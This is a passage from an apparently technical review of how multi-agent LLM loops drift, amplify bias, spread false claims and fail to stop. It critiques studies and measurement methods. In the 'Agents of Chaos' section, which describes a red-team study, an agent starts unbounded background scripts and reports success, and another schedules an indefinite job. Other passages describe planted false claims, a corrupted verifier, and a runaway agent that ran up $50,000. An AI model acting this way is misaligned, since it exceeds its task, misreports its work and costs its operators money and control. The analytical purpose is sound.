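But the comparison is unfair to the groups. A group passed only if all four agents avoided the stereotype, while the baseline required only one agent to avoid it. Four Llama agents that never communicated would pass 19% of the time if their errors were independent ($0.66^4 \approx 0.19$), and 66% if they always made the same errors. The cooperating agents' 59.6% lies between these figures, so it doesn't show whether communication made them more or less biased. A fairer baseline would be four agents that exchange no messages.

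Another of their measures avoids this problem by dividing the number of stereotyped answers in a later round by the number before any exchange. Among agents representing conflicting groups, this ratio exceeded 2 for GPT agents that cooperated or debated and 3 for Qwen agents that competed, but it fell slightly for GPT agents that competed. Bias therefore did grow in several of these settings. New stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first round of exchange, so a limit of a few cycles would come too late to prevent this.

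Later work leaves the general question open. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) reports that persistently biased agents pulled neutral Llama 3.2 agents towards their views faster and further than in a mathematical model of opinion change. The comparison has no single-agent baseline, so it doesn't show that interaction made the group more biased than one model would be alone. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that little is known about whether exchanges between agents strengthen or weaken the effect of their individual biases.

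### Agreement and confidence

Once a bias or an error has spread, the agents agree, and their agreement can look like evidence. Suppose that two agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently and give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94.$$

If the second agent just repeats the first one's answer, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. In a loop, each agent has usually seen the other's answer, so their accuracy when they agree is probably between 80% and what it would be if they had answered independently. Software that treats every agreement as independent confirmation will overestimate how likely the answer is to be right.

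Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tried to measure this with six agents that answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In undisturbed runs, the share of false claims stayed at about 0.6% throughout. Jamshidi also tested a corrupted verifier, which was meant to check claims but was biased towards accepting false ones. The share of false claims then rose from 8.9% to 16.4%, and confidence in them rose from 0.60 to 0.64 between the first two rounds. When compromised agents planted false claims instead, the share of false claims also rose, but confidence in them fell over the same two rounds.

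On these figures, agents don't lead each other into false beliefs without outside interference, and a bad checker does more harm than a bad participant. However, the figures are hard to trust. One table gives the final rate of false claims in undisturbed runs as 1.8% instead of 0.6%. Six agents answering every question for five rounds would produce 39,510 outputs in a single run, yet the paper reports 31,608 in total and 100 runs of each configuration. The work is better treated as a description of a plausible mechanism than as a measurement of it.

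### A critic from another model

If shared blind spots are the problem, a critic from a different model should help. Suppose the writer's model misses 40% of errors. A critic from the same model may miss exactly the same ones, but if a different model independently misses 40%, both would miss only 16%. Real models are trained on similar text, so their blind spots probably overlap enough to push that figure above 16%.

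There is little direct evidence. Pan and colleagues never used different models as writer and critic, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a model also favours text from closely related models. Jamshidi did compare groups of six agents under attack and without a defence.

| Group | Share of false claims |
|---|---|
| Six GPT-5.3 agents | 14.8% |
| Six Qwen3.8-Max agents | 10.4% |
| Six DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents | 8.8% |
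| Two of each | 11.8% |

The mixed group did about as well as the average of the other three and worse than DeepSeek alone. If these numbers are right, a critic's ability matters more than whether it differs from the writer. Xu and colleagues provide some support for this. In their study, the self-bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after about five cycles, while that of the two smaller ones kept growing. A developer with access to a stronger model should probably use it as the critic before trying a different model of the same quality.

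### Tests, references and source documents

An outside check can detect errors that both agents miss, because it uses information that neither agent produced. In the clearest demonstration, Xu and colleagues replaced each model's feedback on its own work with feedback from a program that had access to a correct translation. The program reported where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them. With this feedback, translation quality rose over five cycles for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. In the sentence about the mice, two revisions improved the human rating from −11 to −1.

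This is an upper limit rather than a practical method, because anyone who already has the correct translation doesn't need the loop. But GPT-4 could repair the sentence when given the locations of the errors, which suggests that the original loop failed mainly at detecting them.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) tested this on a realistic task, writing cloud configuration files. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote the files and revised them for up to five rounds. A program called Checkov tested the files against a list of security rules, and the models received the failed checks as feedback. Across 5,968 runs, the average pass rate rose from 73% to 83% by the third round and then hardly changed. Files that passed every check left the loop early, so the later averages describe the harder cases.

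They present this as a conceptual replication of the work by Shukla and colleagues. The result is the opposite, but it doesn't contradict that work, because these files initially failed about a quarter of the checks, which left many errors to remove, and the feedback named specific faults instead of asking for general improvement.

Repairs still caused new failures. In 13.8% of the runs, a check that had passed in one round failed in the next. Most of these cases were ambiguous, because a file can describe several components and the same check may pass for one and fail for another. In 3.3% of the runs, a check went from passing for every component to failing for every component. Of all the checks that stopped passing, including the ambiguous cases, 37% passed again later in the run. Rounds that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds, so it may help to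 tell the writer to change only what the critic has flagged. Agyekum and Santos suggest this but haven't tested it.

The main weakness of this result is that Checkov both guided the revisions and measured their success, so a flaw it doesn't recognise would affect neither. Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in their own loops and tested a gate that rejected any revision in which a static analyser found new flaws. With the gate, hidden damage, such as a deleted input check that triggers no rule, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. If each rate comes from 96 chains, that is 12 chains against 20, a difference that could be due to chance. But the results don't show that the gate prevented hidden damage.

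Their remedy is to list the protective parts of the code and reject any revision that removes one. They report that this, combined with the other checks, reduced hidden damage to 2.1%, although they designed both the remedy and the test. The same idea would work for prose. The software could keep a list of facts from the source document and reject any draft that drops or changes one. The software should also hide some checks from both agents and use them only to measure the result, so that the writer can't tailor its revisions to them.

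## How is drift per cycle measured?

A hidden check is useful only if it measures something that changes when the loop drifts. Developers can measure how much the text changed in the last cycle, how much it now differs from the original, how strongly it shows one property, or how many of the original facts and rules it still contains. A loop can drift badly while any one of these measures barely changes.

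### Step distance and anchor distance

Suppose that each cycle moves the output by a step distance of 0.005. For small angles, cosine distance is about half the square of the angle in radians, so this step is an angle of about 0.1 radian, or just under 6 degrees. If ten cycles all turn the embedding in the same direction, the angles add up to 1 radian and the anchor distance is

$$1-\cos 1 \approx 0.46.$$

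If every cycle turns it in a random direction, the total grows much more slowly. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the cosines multiply:

$$1-(\cos 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.05.$$

| Cycles | Step distance | Anchor distance, same direction | Anchor distance, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
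| 5 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 1.42 | 0.10 |

An alarm set to a step distance of 0.06 would never go off in either loop. An alarm set to an anchor distance of 0.06 would go off in cycle 4 of the first loop and cycle 13 of the second.

Using both measures together gives more information than either alone. In the first loop, the anchor distance after ten cycles is about nine times the sum of the steps, and in the second it is about equal to the sum. If a text only switches between equivalent wordings, the steps can be large while the anchor distance stays small. Tacheny's paraphrase loop was close to this last case. Its 50 steps of at least 0.05 add up to 2.5 or more, but it ended only about 0.25 from the original. (His calibrated scale is not cosine distance, so the comparison is rough.)

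Anchor distance can't distinguish drift from improvement, because a writer that follows good advice also moves away from its first draft. The distance can also stay constant while the text keeps changing, just as a point can move around a circle without getting further from the centre. Once the original subject is gone, further changes may hardly affect the distance.

For a writing task, it is probably better to measure drift from the first acceptable draft than from the request, and to check the task's requirements separately. A request for a haiku and a good haiku are different kinds of text, so their embeddings may be far apart before any drift occurs.

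Neither distance detects alternation reliably. Kaplanski tests for it by taking the average distance between successive outputs and subtracting the average distance between outputs two calls apart. A positive result means the text tends to return to where it was two calls earlier.

### A changed number or a missing "not"

An embedding model represents a whole text as one list of numbers, which mostly reflects the text's main subject. "The legal team has approved the message" and "The legal team has not approved the message" have the same subject and nearly all the same words, and people write both in similar contexts. A model trained to place texts on the same subject close together may barely separate them. The same applies to a fine of £50,000 and a fine of £80,000.

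The problem gets worse as texts get longer. As a rough illustration, suppose a model averages 200 token vectors, each of length 1, and the average has length 0.5. Replacing one of these vectors with another of the same length at right angles to it moves the average by about 0.007. This turns the average by roughly 0.014 radian, giving a cosine distance of 0.0001, a fiftieth of the step in the earlier example. The change can be larger in real models, by an amount that depends on the model, because a word like "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it.

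A developer can test this in an afternoon by deleting a "not" or changing a figure in each of several typical outputs, then comparing the resulting distances with those of harmless paraphrases. If the paraphrases are further away, no distance threshold can catch the errors without also rejecting the paraphrases. Fitting the scale to human judgements, as Tacheny does, doesn't help. His method rescales the similarities without changing their order, so if a sentence with the opposite meaning was closer to the original than a paraphrase was, it stays closer.

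His fitted scale does make thresholds easier to choose. He looks at pairs of sentences that people judged to be very similar and finds the value that 95% of them exceed, which is about 0.65 for his embedding model. This value has a clear meaning as a threshold, although another embedding model would need its own threshold.

The choice of measurement can even reverse the conclusion about a loop. Tacheny and Kaplanski both had a model repeatedly summarise a text and negate it. Tacheny found no stable clusters and called the loop exploratory, but Kaplanski's runs kept returning to the same regions, so he called it absorbing. They used different models, but Kaplanski also reduced the embeddings to ten dimensions, fitted to runs on many subjects at once. Differences between subjects probably dominated those dimensions, so a run that kept its subject while reversing its claims would have appeared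 to stay in place. Analysis of his clusters by a separate model showed that the texts had kept their subjects and settled into a fixed pattern of summary and antithesis.

### Scores and checks

A score for one property is easier to interpret than a distance, because it gives the direction of the change as well as its size.

| Measure | Detects well | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step distance | Sudden jumps | Slow movement in one direction |
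| Anchor distance | Gradual loss of the subject | Reversed claims and altered numbers |
| Score for one property | The size and direction of a known bias | Changes in any other property |
| Check of facts or rules | Lost or altered content | Anything not on the list |

Some scores also stop tracking drift as they near the end of their scale. Once toxicity is close to 0, it can hardly fall further, even if the text keeps getting blander. Length doesn't have this problem and is trivial to measure, but a text can lose all its facts without getting shorter.

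To measure an agent's position on an issue, the software can copy the agent's state after every cycle, ask the copy the same question about the issue each time, and keep the answers out of the loop so that they don't influence it. Another model can rate the answers on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. The same model should rate every answer, because two rating models can differ as much as they did in the echoing experiments.

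Fact checks have to work in both directions. Suppose the original contains ten facts, and the latest version keeps four of them and adds one false claim. Four of the latest version's five claims are correct, so checking it against the original gives 80%. Checking the original against the latest version gives 40%, because six facts are missing.

The list should also include what each fact refers to, because a number can stay the same while its meaning changes, as in the story about the lorry.

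### How much two identical runs differ

Measuring drift also requires a comparison with ordinary random variation. Kaplanski ran the most detailed experiment on this. In his main set-up, GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps under the append rule, which corresponds to 15 cycles of a two-agent loop.

He used 50 starting texts from five groups, such as practical advice and philosophy, and ran each four times without interference. In other runs, he inserted extra text at step 15. This tests the loop's gain because it shows whether a deviation fades or persists. The figures here are for the type of inserted text that disturbed this loop most.

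For each step, he embedded the last 4,000 characters of the state, which contain six or seven outputs. He reduced each embedding from 1,536 numbers to ten and used a standard algorithm to sort all the states into 12 clusters. Two runs count as ending differently if their last states are in different clusters.

Undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended differently 34.7% of the time, a rate called the stochastic floor. If a developer changes a prompt and half of the runs then end in a different cluster, the developer can't attribute that whole half to the new prompt, because about 35% of all runs would probably have ended differently anyway.

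The floor is less precise than Kaplanski reports. The 95% confidence interval of 31.0% to 38.6% is based on 600 ordered pairs, which count each pair twice, once in each direction. Recalculating with the 300 distinct pairs gives an interval of about 30% to 40%, and even this is too narrow because the pairs share runs.

The floor measures how far apart runs end up, so it can miss drift that all runs share. If every run of the story loop lost its robot in the same way, the floor would be close to zero. In the linear model, the push moves all runs in the same direction, and the noise spreads them apart. Comparing runs with each other reveals only the noise, so a developer also has to compare them with the original.

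### Raw, net and persistent change

Kaplanski measures the effect of an inserted text in three ways. Raw change is the share of disturbed runs that ended in a different cluster from their paired control. Net change is raw change minus the floor. Persistent change counts only runs that moved to another cluster when the text was inserted and were still in that cluster at the end. The largest insertion was 400 tokens, or about 300 words.

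| Inserted tokens | Raw change | Net change, in percentage points | Persistent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

Under the raw measure, about 40 tokens were enough to change half of the outcomes, but even 400 tokens changed far fewer than half under the other two.

Net change understates the effect, though, because it can't reach 100 points. With a floor of 34.7%, the maximum is 65.3. Suppose that the insertion redirected a share $q$ of the runs to a different cluster from their control, and left the rest as variable as before. Then

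$$0.67 = q + (1-q)\times 0.347,$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.49. A net change of 32 points could therefore mean that the insertion redirected about half of the runs.

Persistent change can also be too low, because it only counts runs that changed cluster immediately. At 400 tokens, 69 of 200 runs did so. By the end, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved to another. A run that moved away gradually over the next ten steps would not count, so persistent change is a poor measure of slow drift, although it suits a test of whether a sudden disturbance lasts.

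The persistence rate also depends heavily on how the clusters are drawn and how much text is embedded, so it means little without a description of the measurement. On the same runs at 400 tokens, the rate was 10% with four clusters, 16% with twelve and 39.5% with an algorithm that set the number of clusters automatically. When Kaplanski embedded only the latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters, the rate with twelve clusters rose from 16% to 27%.

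### Bounded and full memory

In the runs above, the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a limit of 200,000 characters, so no text was dropped within 30 steps. With this limit, 53% of the runs with 400 inserted tokens left their cluster at the insertion and ended outside it. With 1,500 tokens, 79% did, and 51% ended in the same new cluster.

The counts for bounded memory put 28% of runs outside the original cluster at 400 tokens. The paper's summary gives about 36%, which is more than the 34.5% of runs that changed cluster at the insertion, so the two figures must come from different calculations. Kaplanski concludes that a loop with bounded memory recovers because the software trims the inserted text after another 10 to 15 steps, and the model then returns to its usual behavior.

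This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't explain the gap at 400 tokens.

| Runs with 400 inserted tokens | Bounded memory | Full memory |
|---|---|---|
| Changed cluster at the insertion | 34.5% | 68% |
| Of these, ended outside the original cluster | 81% | 78% |
| Of these, ended in the same new cluster | 46% | 43% |

Runs that had changed cluster were about equally likely to stay out of their original cluster in both set-ups. Nearly all of the difference between the set-ups arose at insertion, when the memory limit should have had no effect. Kaplanski estimates that the state had about 10,000 characters at that point and that inserting 400 tokens adds about 1,600, so the software had not yet removed anything.

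The most likely explanation is that he fitted the clusters separately in the two experiments, and the same movement crossed a boundary more often in one than in the other. Applying one set of clusters to both experiments would settle this. Until then, the comparison is weak evidence that a longer memory makes disturbances last.

The length of the run also affects the result. With full memory and 2,000 inserted tokens, the share of runs in the same new cluster was about 31% after 30 steps and 46% after 80, measured with the same clusters. Part of the difference arose because the measured window was mostly inserted text right after the insertion. Waiting three steps before recording the new cluster removes much of that problem.

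### Other update rules and other models

Under the replace rule, text inserted in place of the model's output becomes the entire next state, so the run has changed by definition. In Kaplanski's two replace loops, 90 to 98% of such runs ended in a different cluster, compared with 12 to 32% when the model saw the inserted text during one call but its own output became the next state.

Each loop has its own floor, so developers shouldn't subtract one loop's floor from another loop's result. Some of these rates are below the append loop's 35% floor, but that doesn't mean the inserted text made the runs more stable.

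That also makes his dialogue results hard to interpret. In conversations between a curious user and a helpful agent, the raw change was 70% with 20 inserted tokens and 58% with 400. If the insertion caused most of the change, a longer one should presumably have had more effect. These conversations may vary a lot even without an insertion, and measuring their own floor would show whether they do.

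All of these experiments used small OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-nano showed the same broad differences between update rules, but Kaplanski did not remeasure the floor or the persistence rates with it. The starting texts also limit what the results can show, since resampling the five groups of texts gave a 95% interval of 8.5 to 242 tokens for the dose that changed half of the outcomes. The contrast between replace and append loops remained with other embedding models, but individual scores changed up to threefold.

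Stability in his sense also doesn't depend on whether the loop's claims are true. A loop that settles on a false claim and repeats it for 20 steps is very stable, and inserting the correct answer would count as a disturbance.

### Comparing what one agent sent with what the other received

All the measures so far are based on the text itself. Hafez and colleagues instead measure the connections between messages and call a change in them structural drift. They check whether each message reaches the next stage intact and whether it still influences the reply.

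The first property is called closure. If the software is supposed to pass a message on unchanged, the text one agent sends must equal the text the other receives. If it is supposed to shorten or filter the message, the received text must equal the result of that operation. A loop that silently drops the last paragraph of every critique fails this test even if all its outputs look fine.

Checking closure requires separate records of each message as sent and as received. Hafez and colleagues had only one record of each message and used it for both, so closure held automatically in their data. Their summary measure of closure compares how varied the sent and received messages are, so it would not detect two messages that swapped places. When the software should pass messages on unchanged, comparing the two texts character by character is simpler and more reliable.

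Their second measure is the contribution of a message. Suppose that a writer has received a critique $S$, sends a draft $A$ and gets back the next critique $S'$. The contribution of the draft is

$$\varepsilon_A = 1 - \frac{H(S' \mid S, A)}{H(S' \mid S)}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The denominator is the uncertainty about the next critique given only the previous one, and the numerator is the uncertainty left given the draft as well.

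For example, suppose the critic is equally likely to approve or ask for changes, whatever it wrote before, so its verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the type of draft determines the verdict, the contribution is 1. If the verdict follows the type of draft 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the contribution is 0.53. If the critic ignores the draft and picks its verdict at random, the contribution is 0.

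If the critic always approves, there is no uncertainty to explain, so the contribution is undefined. The same happens when two agents endlessly repeat one message. A monitor based on this measure would therefore need a separate rule for these failures, which are among the most common.

Hafez and colleagues tested the measure on 58 conversations between a person and a model and on eight 25-turn runs between two models. They replaced each message with one from another turn of the same record. This lowered the contribution by a median of 87 to 92%, depending on how they chose the replacement, so the measure does depend on which message preceded each reply.

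The method needs a lot of data, however. In the conversations with a person, only 25 of the 58 readings for the model's side could be told apart from chance. Hafez and colleagues pooled all eight runs between two models. The method also sorts messages into a few broad groups, so changing a number in a message has no effect on the result if the message stays in the same group. None of the tests included a real fault, and the researchers say they have not validated a detector. For now, the most practical part of the work is the idea of logging both sides of every handover.

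### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into one score, the Agent Stability Index. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable, and the index is a weighted average of four groups of these measures.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
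| Use of tools | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, their settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement, messages per handover, keeping to roles |
| Behaviour | 0.20 | Output length, new types of error, interventions by people |

The first 20 interactions serve as a baseline. The index covers a moving window of 50 interactions, and drift counts as detected when the index falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

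Rath's reported results all come from a simulation of 847 workflows meant to behave like systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The paper's limitations section mentions financial services data and observation periods of up to 18 months, so readers could easily think someone had observed real systems. Because the figures only describe how the simulation behaves under its assumptions, they aren't evidence of how often or how quickly real agents drift.

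The index could still be useful without these figures, but its weights can hide a complete failure in one area. If coordination failed completely while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.75, which isn't below the threshold. If the only failure were that agents stopped keeping to their roles, it would be about 0.92, so a customer agent that had started talking as if it were the hotel would hardly affect the score. A separate alarm for each measure would avoid this.

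The windows are also too long for many loops. If each message counts as one interaction, a two-agent loop that runs for ten cycles has only 20 interactions and would end just as the baseline was complete. The index is better suited to systems that run for weeks, though the baseline could still include drift from the first 20 interactions.

### A procedure for measuring a loop

To measure drift, the software should first log each agent's output and the exact text that agent received in every cycle, along with the model versions, sampling settings, update rule and length limit. Researchers can use the log to apply a new measure later without rerunning the loop.

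The developer then runs the unchanged loop many times from the same starting texts, for as many cycles as it will run in practice. Kaplanski recommends adding more kinds of starting text before adding more runs of each, because his results varied widely between groups.

These runs give the floor for each cycle, which is the average distance between two runs from the same text. With cosine distance, there is a simple way to separate shared drift from random scatter:

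$$\text{shared drift} = \text{average anchor distance} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average distance between runs}.$$

This holds because the cosine distance between two arrows of length 1 is half the squared straight-line distance between their tips. If the runs are on average 0.30 from the original and 0.20 from each other, scatter accounts for 0.10 of the anchor distance and shared drift for the remaining 0.20. The floor is also a starting point for an alarm threshold.

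The next step is to estimate push and gain for a property that matters, such as positivity. Fitting a line to successive scores within a run can make noise look like a force that pulls the loop back, as in the experiments by Dongre and colleagues. It is safer to start one group of runs from low-scoring texts and another from high-scoring ones, then measure how quickly the gap between their average scores closes. For the two agents in the worked example, with a gain of 0.81 and a push of 0.092, the averages would change as follows:

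| Cycle | Low start | High start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The gain is the factor by which the gap shrinks per cycle. If the gap falls from 0.80 to 0.28 over five cycles, the gain is $(0.28/0.80)^{1/5} \approx 0.81$. The push is the value after any one cycle minus the gain times the value before it, for example $-0.232 - 0.81 \times (-0.40) = 0.092$. If the gap closes unevenly, the gain is probably changing between cycles, and one number can't describe the loop. The estimate should be repeated for later cycles if the length limit begins to remove the original task.

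The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the gain. With 20 runs in each group and the same noise as in the worked example, the gap after five cycles would have a 95% margin of about ±0.07. The gain could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.85, and the total drift from 4.3 to 6.5 times the first cycle's shift. Each run counts as one observation, however many cycles it has, because successive cycles in a run depend on each other. If several runs share a starting text, the calculation should resample whole texts instead of single runs. If the range for the gain includes 1, the measurements can't rule out that the drift will keep growing.

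## Why do loops fail to stop, and when does an iteration limit work?

A loop ends only when the surrounding software ends it. In many loops, the software waits for one of the agents to write a specific phrase, such as APPROVE. If the agent never writes it, the software keeps calling both models.

### Four ways to keep going

The simplest endless loop occurs when two agents must each answer every message, including thanks, goodbyes and even requests to stop. A language model returns some text whenever the software calls it, so an agent can stay silent only if the developer provides a way, such as a code word that the software discards instead of passing on.

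Two agents can also undo each other's changes. Suppose an editor must keep a notice under 100 words, and a reviewer must make sure it explains every technical term. If the explanations don't fit, the editor cuts them and the reviewer has them put back, cycle after cycle. Both agents are doing their jobs correctly, so a better model may not help. The developer has to decide which requirement matters more.

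In a third form, the critic never approves. A critic that must give feedback on every message will usually find something to say even about a good draft. The critic may also be right to withhold approval, because some tasks are impossible with the information the agents have.

Suppose a loop handles 10,000 tasks a day and 100 of them are impossible. The critic has a 50% chance of approving each of the others in any cycle, so they take two cycles on average. After ten cycles, only about 10 of the possible tasks are still running, along with all 100 impossible ones. A task still running at that point has a 91% chance of being impossible, so stopping it loses very little. Testing could easily miss the problem, since a random sample of 50 tasks has about a 60% chance of containing no impossible ones.

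Finally, the critic may approve in words that the software doesn't recognise. The table shows what happens if the software searches each message for the word APPROVE in capitals.

| Critic's message | Result of the search | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | Stop | Stop |
| Approved, no further changes. | Continue | Stop |
| I can't APPROVE this version yet. | Stop | Continue |

Ignoring capitals would fix the second case but not the third. Requiring a separate verdict field with only two allowed values is safer. The model may still leave the field empty or misspell the value, so the software should count these failures towards a limit instead of retrying until it gets a valid answer.

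### Nine days of messages

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which each agent answered every message. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of autonomous agents fail. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, used the model Kimi K2.5 and could run commands on their own servers and send messages on Discord.

A false alarm prompted the experiment. The agents' owner saw them replying back and forth, panicked and shut down Flux. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried four ways to produce a real loop, each using requests from someone who did not own the agents.

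| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Ash should check for recently changed files until nothing changes | Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped |
| Ash should write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file | Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported success |
| Ash should compare notes with Flux about recent projects | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, then ended the exchange after about six minutes |
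| Each agent should answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question | The exchange went on for at least nine days |

The agents were following the last request, which gave them no way to finish because every message needed an answer and every answer contained a new question. When the request included a stopping condition, as in the first attempt, Ash stopped.

The conversation began with a question about how agents can coordinate. Ash and Flux then designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. A monitor for repeated text might therefore have found nothing wrong.

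The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which is very little for nine days. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, it would have cost 30 cents. The case is good evidence that two agents can keep talking for a long time, but not that doing so has to be expensive.

The paper's summary describes the conversation as ongoing, while its discussion mentions the owner intervening after more than a week. In neither version did the agents end it themselves. Flux had also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Ending the conversation would not by itself have removed that job or the two scripts Ash had started earlier.

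### A $50,000 loop with one agent

A far more expensive loop involved only one agent. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls to costly online services in less than an hour. With no attacker involved, it ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions.

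*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds a cause. The agent checking a financial company's ledger reached a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. This cause is less certain than the figures, which both articles give, because Churchill is retelling the case on a company blog.

The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 per call. A limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill to around $670. Churchill argues that software should check such a limit before each paid call, because a spending alert may arrive after the money has been spent. He also recommends that an agent stop and ask a person when it can't resolve a tool failure.

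A cap on calls per minute would have stopped the accounting agent but probably not the slow Discord conversation between Ash and Flux. A one-day deadline would have ended that conversation at least eight days early, but it would not have helped with the accounting agent. A cap on total calls could have stopped both.

### A search through 6,549 projects

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find endless loops before they happen. They built IAL-Scan, a program that examines source code without running it. It looks for paths that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding text to the state, with no effective bound.

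They applied it to 6,549 public Python projects, all with at least one star on the code-sharing site GitHub. The projects used eight toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's ADK. The search had five steps:

1. IAL-Scan translates each project into a common list of model calls, tool calls, loops, state changes and limits. This step is necessary because a toolkit can create a loop that the developer never wrote as one. For example, the developer may only add two agents to a group chat.
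2. It builds a graph of which operations can lead to which others and finds every group of operations that can lead back to itself.
3. It discards ordinary loops, such as those that fetch one page of results after another, and loops that an effective bound covers.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates. It can remove candidates but not add any.
5. Two of the researchers check the final alerts by hand.

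The automatic analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 alerts. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

| Type of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Chats between several agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the process | 7 |
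| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

The 14 chats, from 13 projects, are the closest match to a two-agent loop. But the most common problem was a retry, as in the accounting case. A two-agent loop can also contain retries, for instance when the software keeps calling a critic until it returns a verdict in the right format.

One confirmed case, in the LiteRAG project, works almost exactly this way. The software asks a model for a plan and tries to read the reply. If the reply isn't in the expected format, the software ignores the error and asks again. It also asks again if it can read the plan but rejects it. The software doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the loop would continue for as long as the model kept making the same formatting mistake.

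The other six alerts also pointed to real loops, but each had a limit that IAL-Scan had missed. In two projects, the counter was outside the loop. Another project relied on a default limit of three iterations that didn't appear in its own code.

### The test for an effective bound

IAL-Scan first identifies what controls whether the loop continues. This could be a fixed counter, a model's output, the result of a tool call, an error or something outside the program. It then checks whether a limit applies to the whole repeated path. The limit can be a number in the code, a configuration setting or the toolkit's default.

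An exit that depends on the model's output does not guarantee that a loop will stop. In a project called bisheng, the software keeps calling a model for as long as the model's output contains a web search request. After each request, it adds the request and a reply to the message history and sends the longer history back. The loop ends if the output contains no request. This probably happens in most cases, but a developer who saw the exit in the code might assume that the loop was safe.

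A limit in the wrong place also fails the test. For example, an agent may be limited to 10 turns per attempt while an evaluator keeps sending its work back. The limit bounds each attempt but not the loop between the two, because the evaluator can keep requesting new attempts.

In 26 of the 68 cases, a model's output controlled when the loop ended, and in 23 the researchers recorded a missing exit. A case can be in both groups. All 68 lacked a strong limit on the repeated path, which suggests that adding one outer limit would have been the simplest fix in most of them.

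### Why the search does not give a failure rate

The researchers confirmed code that could loop without limit in 0.7% of the projects. They didn't measure how often these loops run forever, and some may have ended every time anyone ran them. In the earlier example with impossible tasks, the code is missing one limit, but only 1% of its runs never end.

The figure probably understates the number of missing limits. Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with a coding agent that could explore each project and a prompt that analysed files one at a time. All three used GPT-5.5. The two other methods flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not, and the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed seven more endless loops. The missed loops mainly involved LangGraph workflows, hand-written loops around tool calls, custom code for coordinating agents, and conversations between several agents without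 an effective limit.

Counting these seven misses, IAL-Scan found 68 of 75 known cases, or 91%. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects where it had already found at least one candidate. Nobody checked the other 6,285 this way, so the seven exclude any loops it missed there. The other methods were also incomplete. The coding agent hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects, and the file-by-file method read only 12,958 of 34,634 files.

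GPT-5.5's review also varied between runs. The automatic analysis gave the same 340 candidates each time, but two repeats of the review kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. The list of 68 came from the first run, so that run's perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy.

Some endless loops can't be seen in source code. Hou and colleagues exclude loops that keep running without making progress if the code's structure doesn't reveal this. The loop between Ash and Flux wouldn't be visible in code either, because it came from an instruction in a chat. To estimate how often loops fail to stop, researchers would need records of many real runs, including those that someone stopped by hand.

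### What toolkit limits count

Toolkits count in different units, so the table compares what a limit of 10 means for two agents that take turns. The AutoGen row uses the message limit from the haiku example. The row for its successor, Microsoft's Agent Framework, uses the group chat with the slogan writer.

| Toolkit | What the limit counts | Full cycles with a limit of 10 | What happens at the limit |
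|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, loop template | Passes through all agents | 10 | The loop ends with the latest draft |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, group chat | Single turns | 5 | The chat ends after the last turn |
| AutoGen, message limit | Messages, including the task | 4 | The run ends with whatever message came last |
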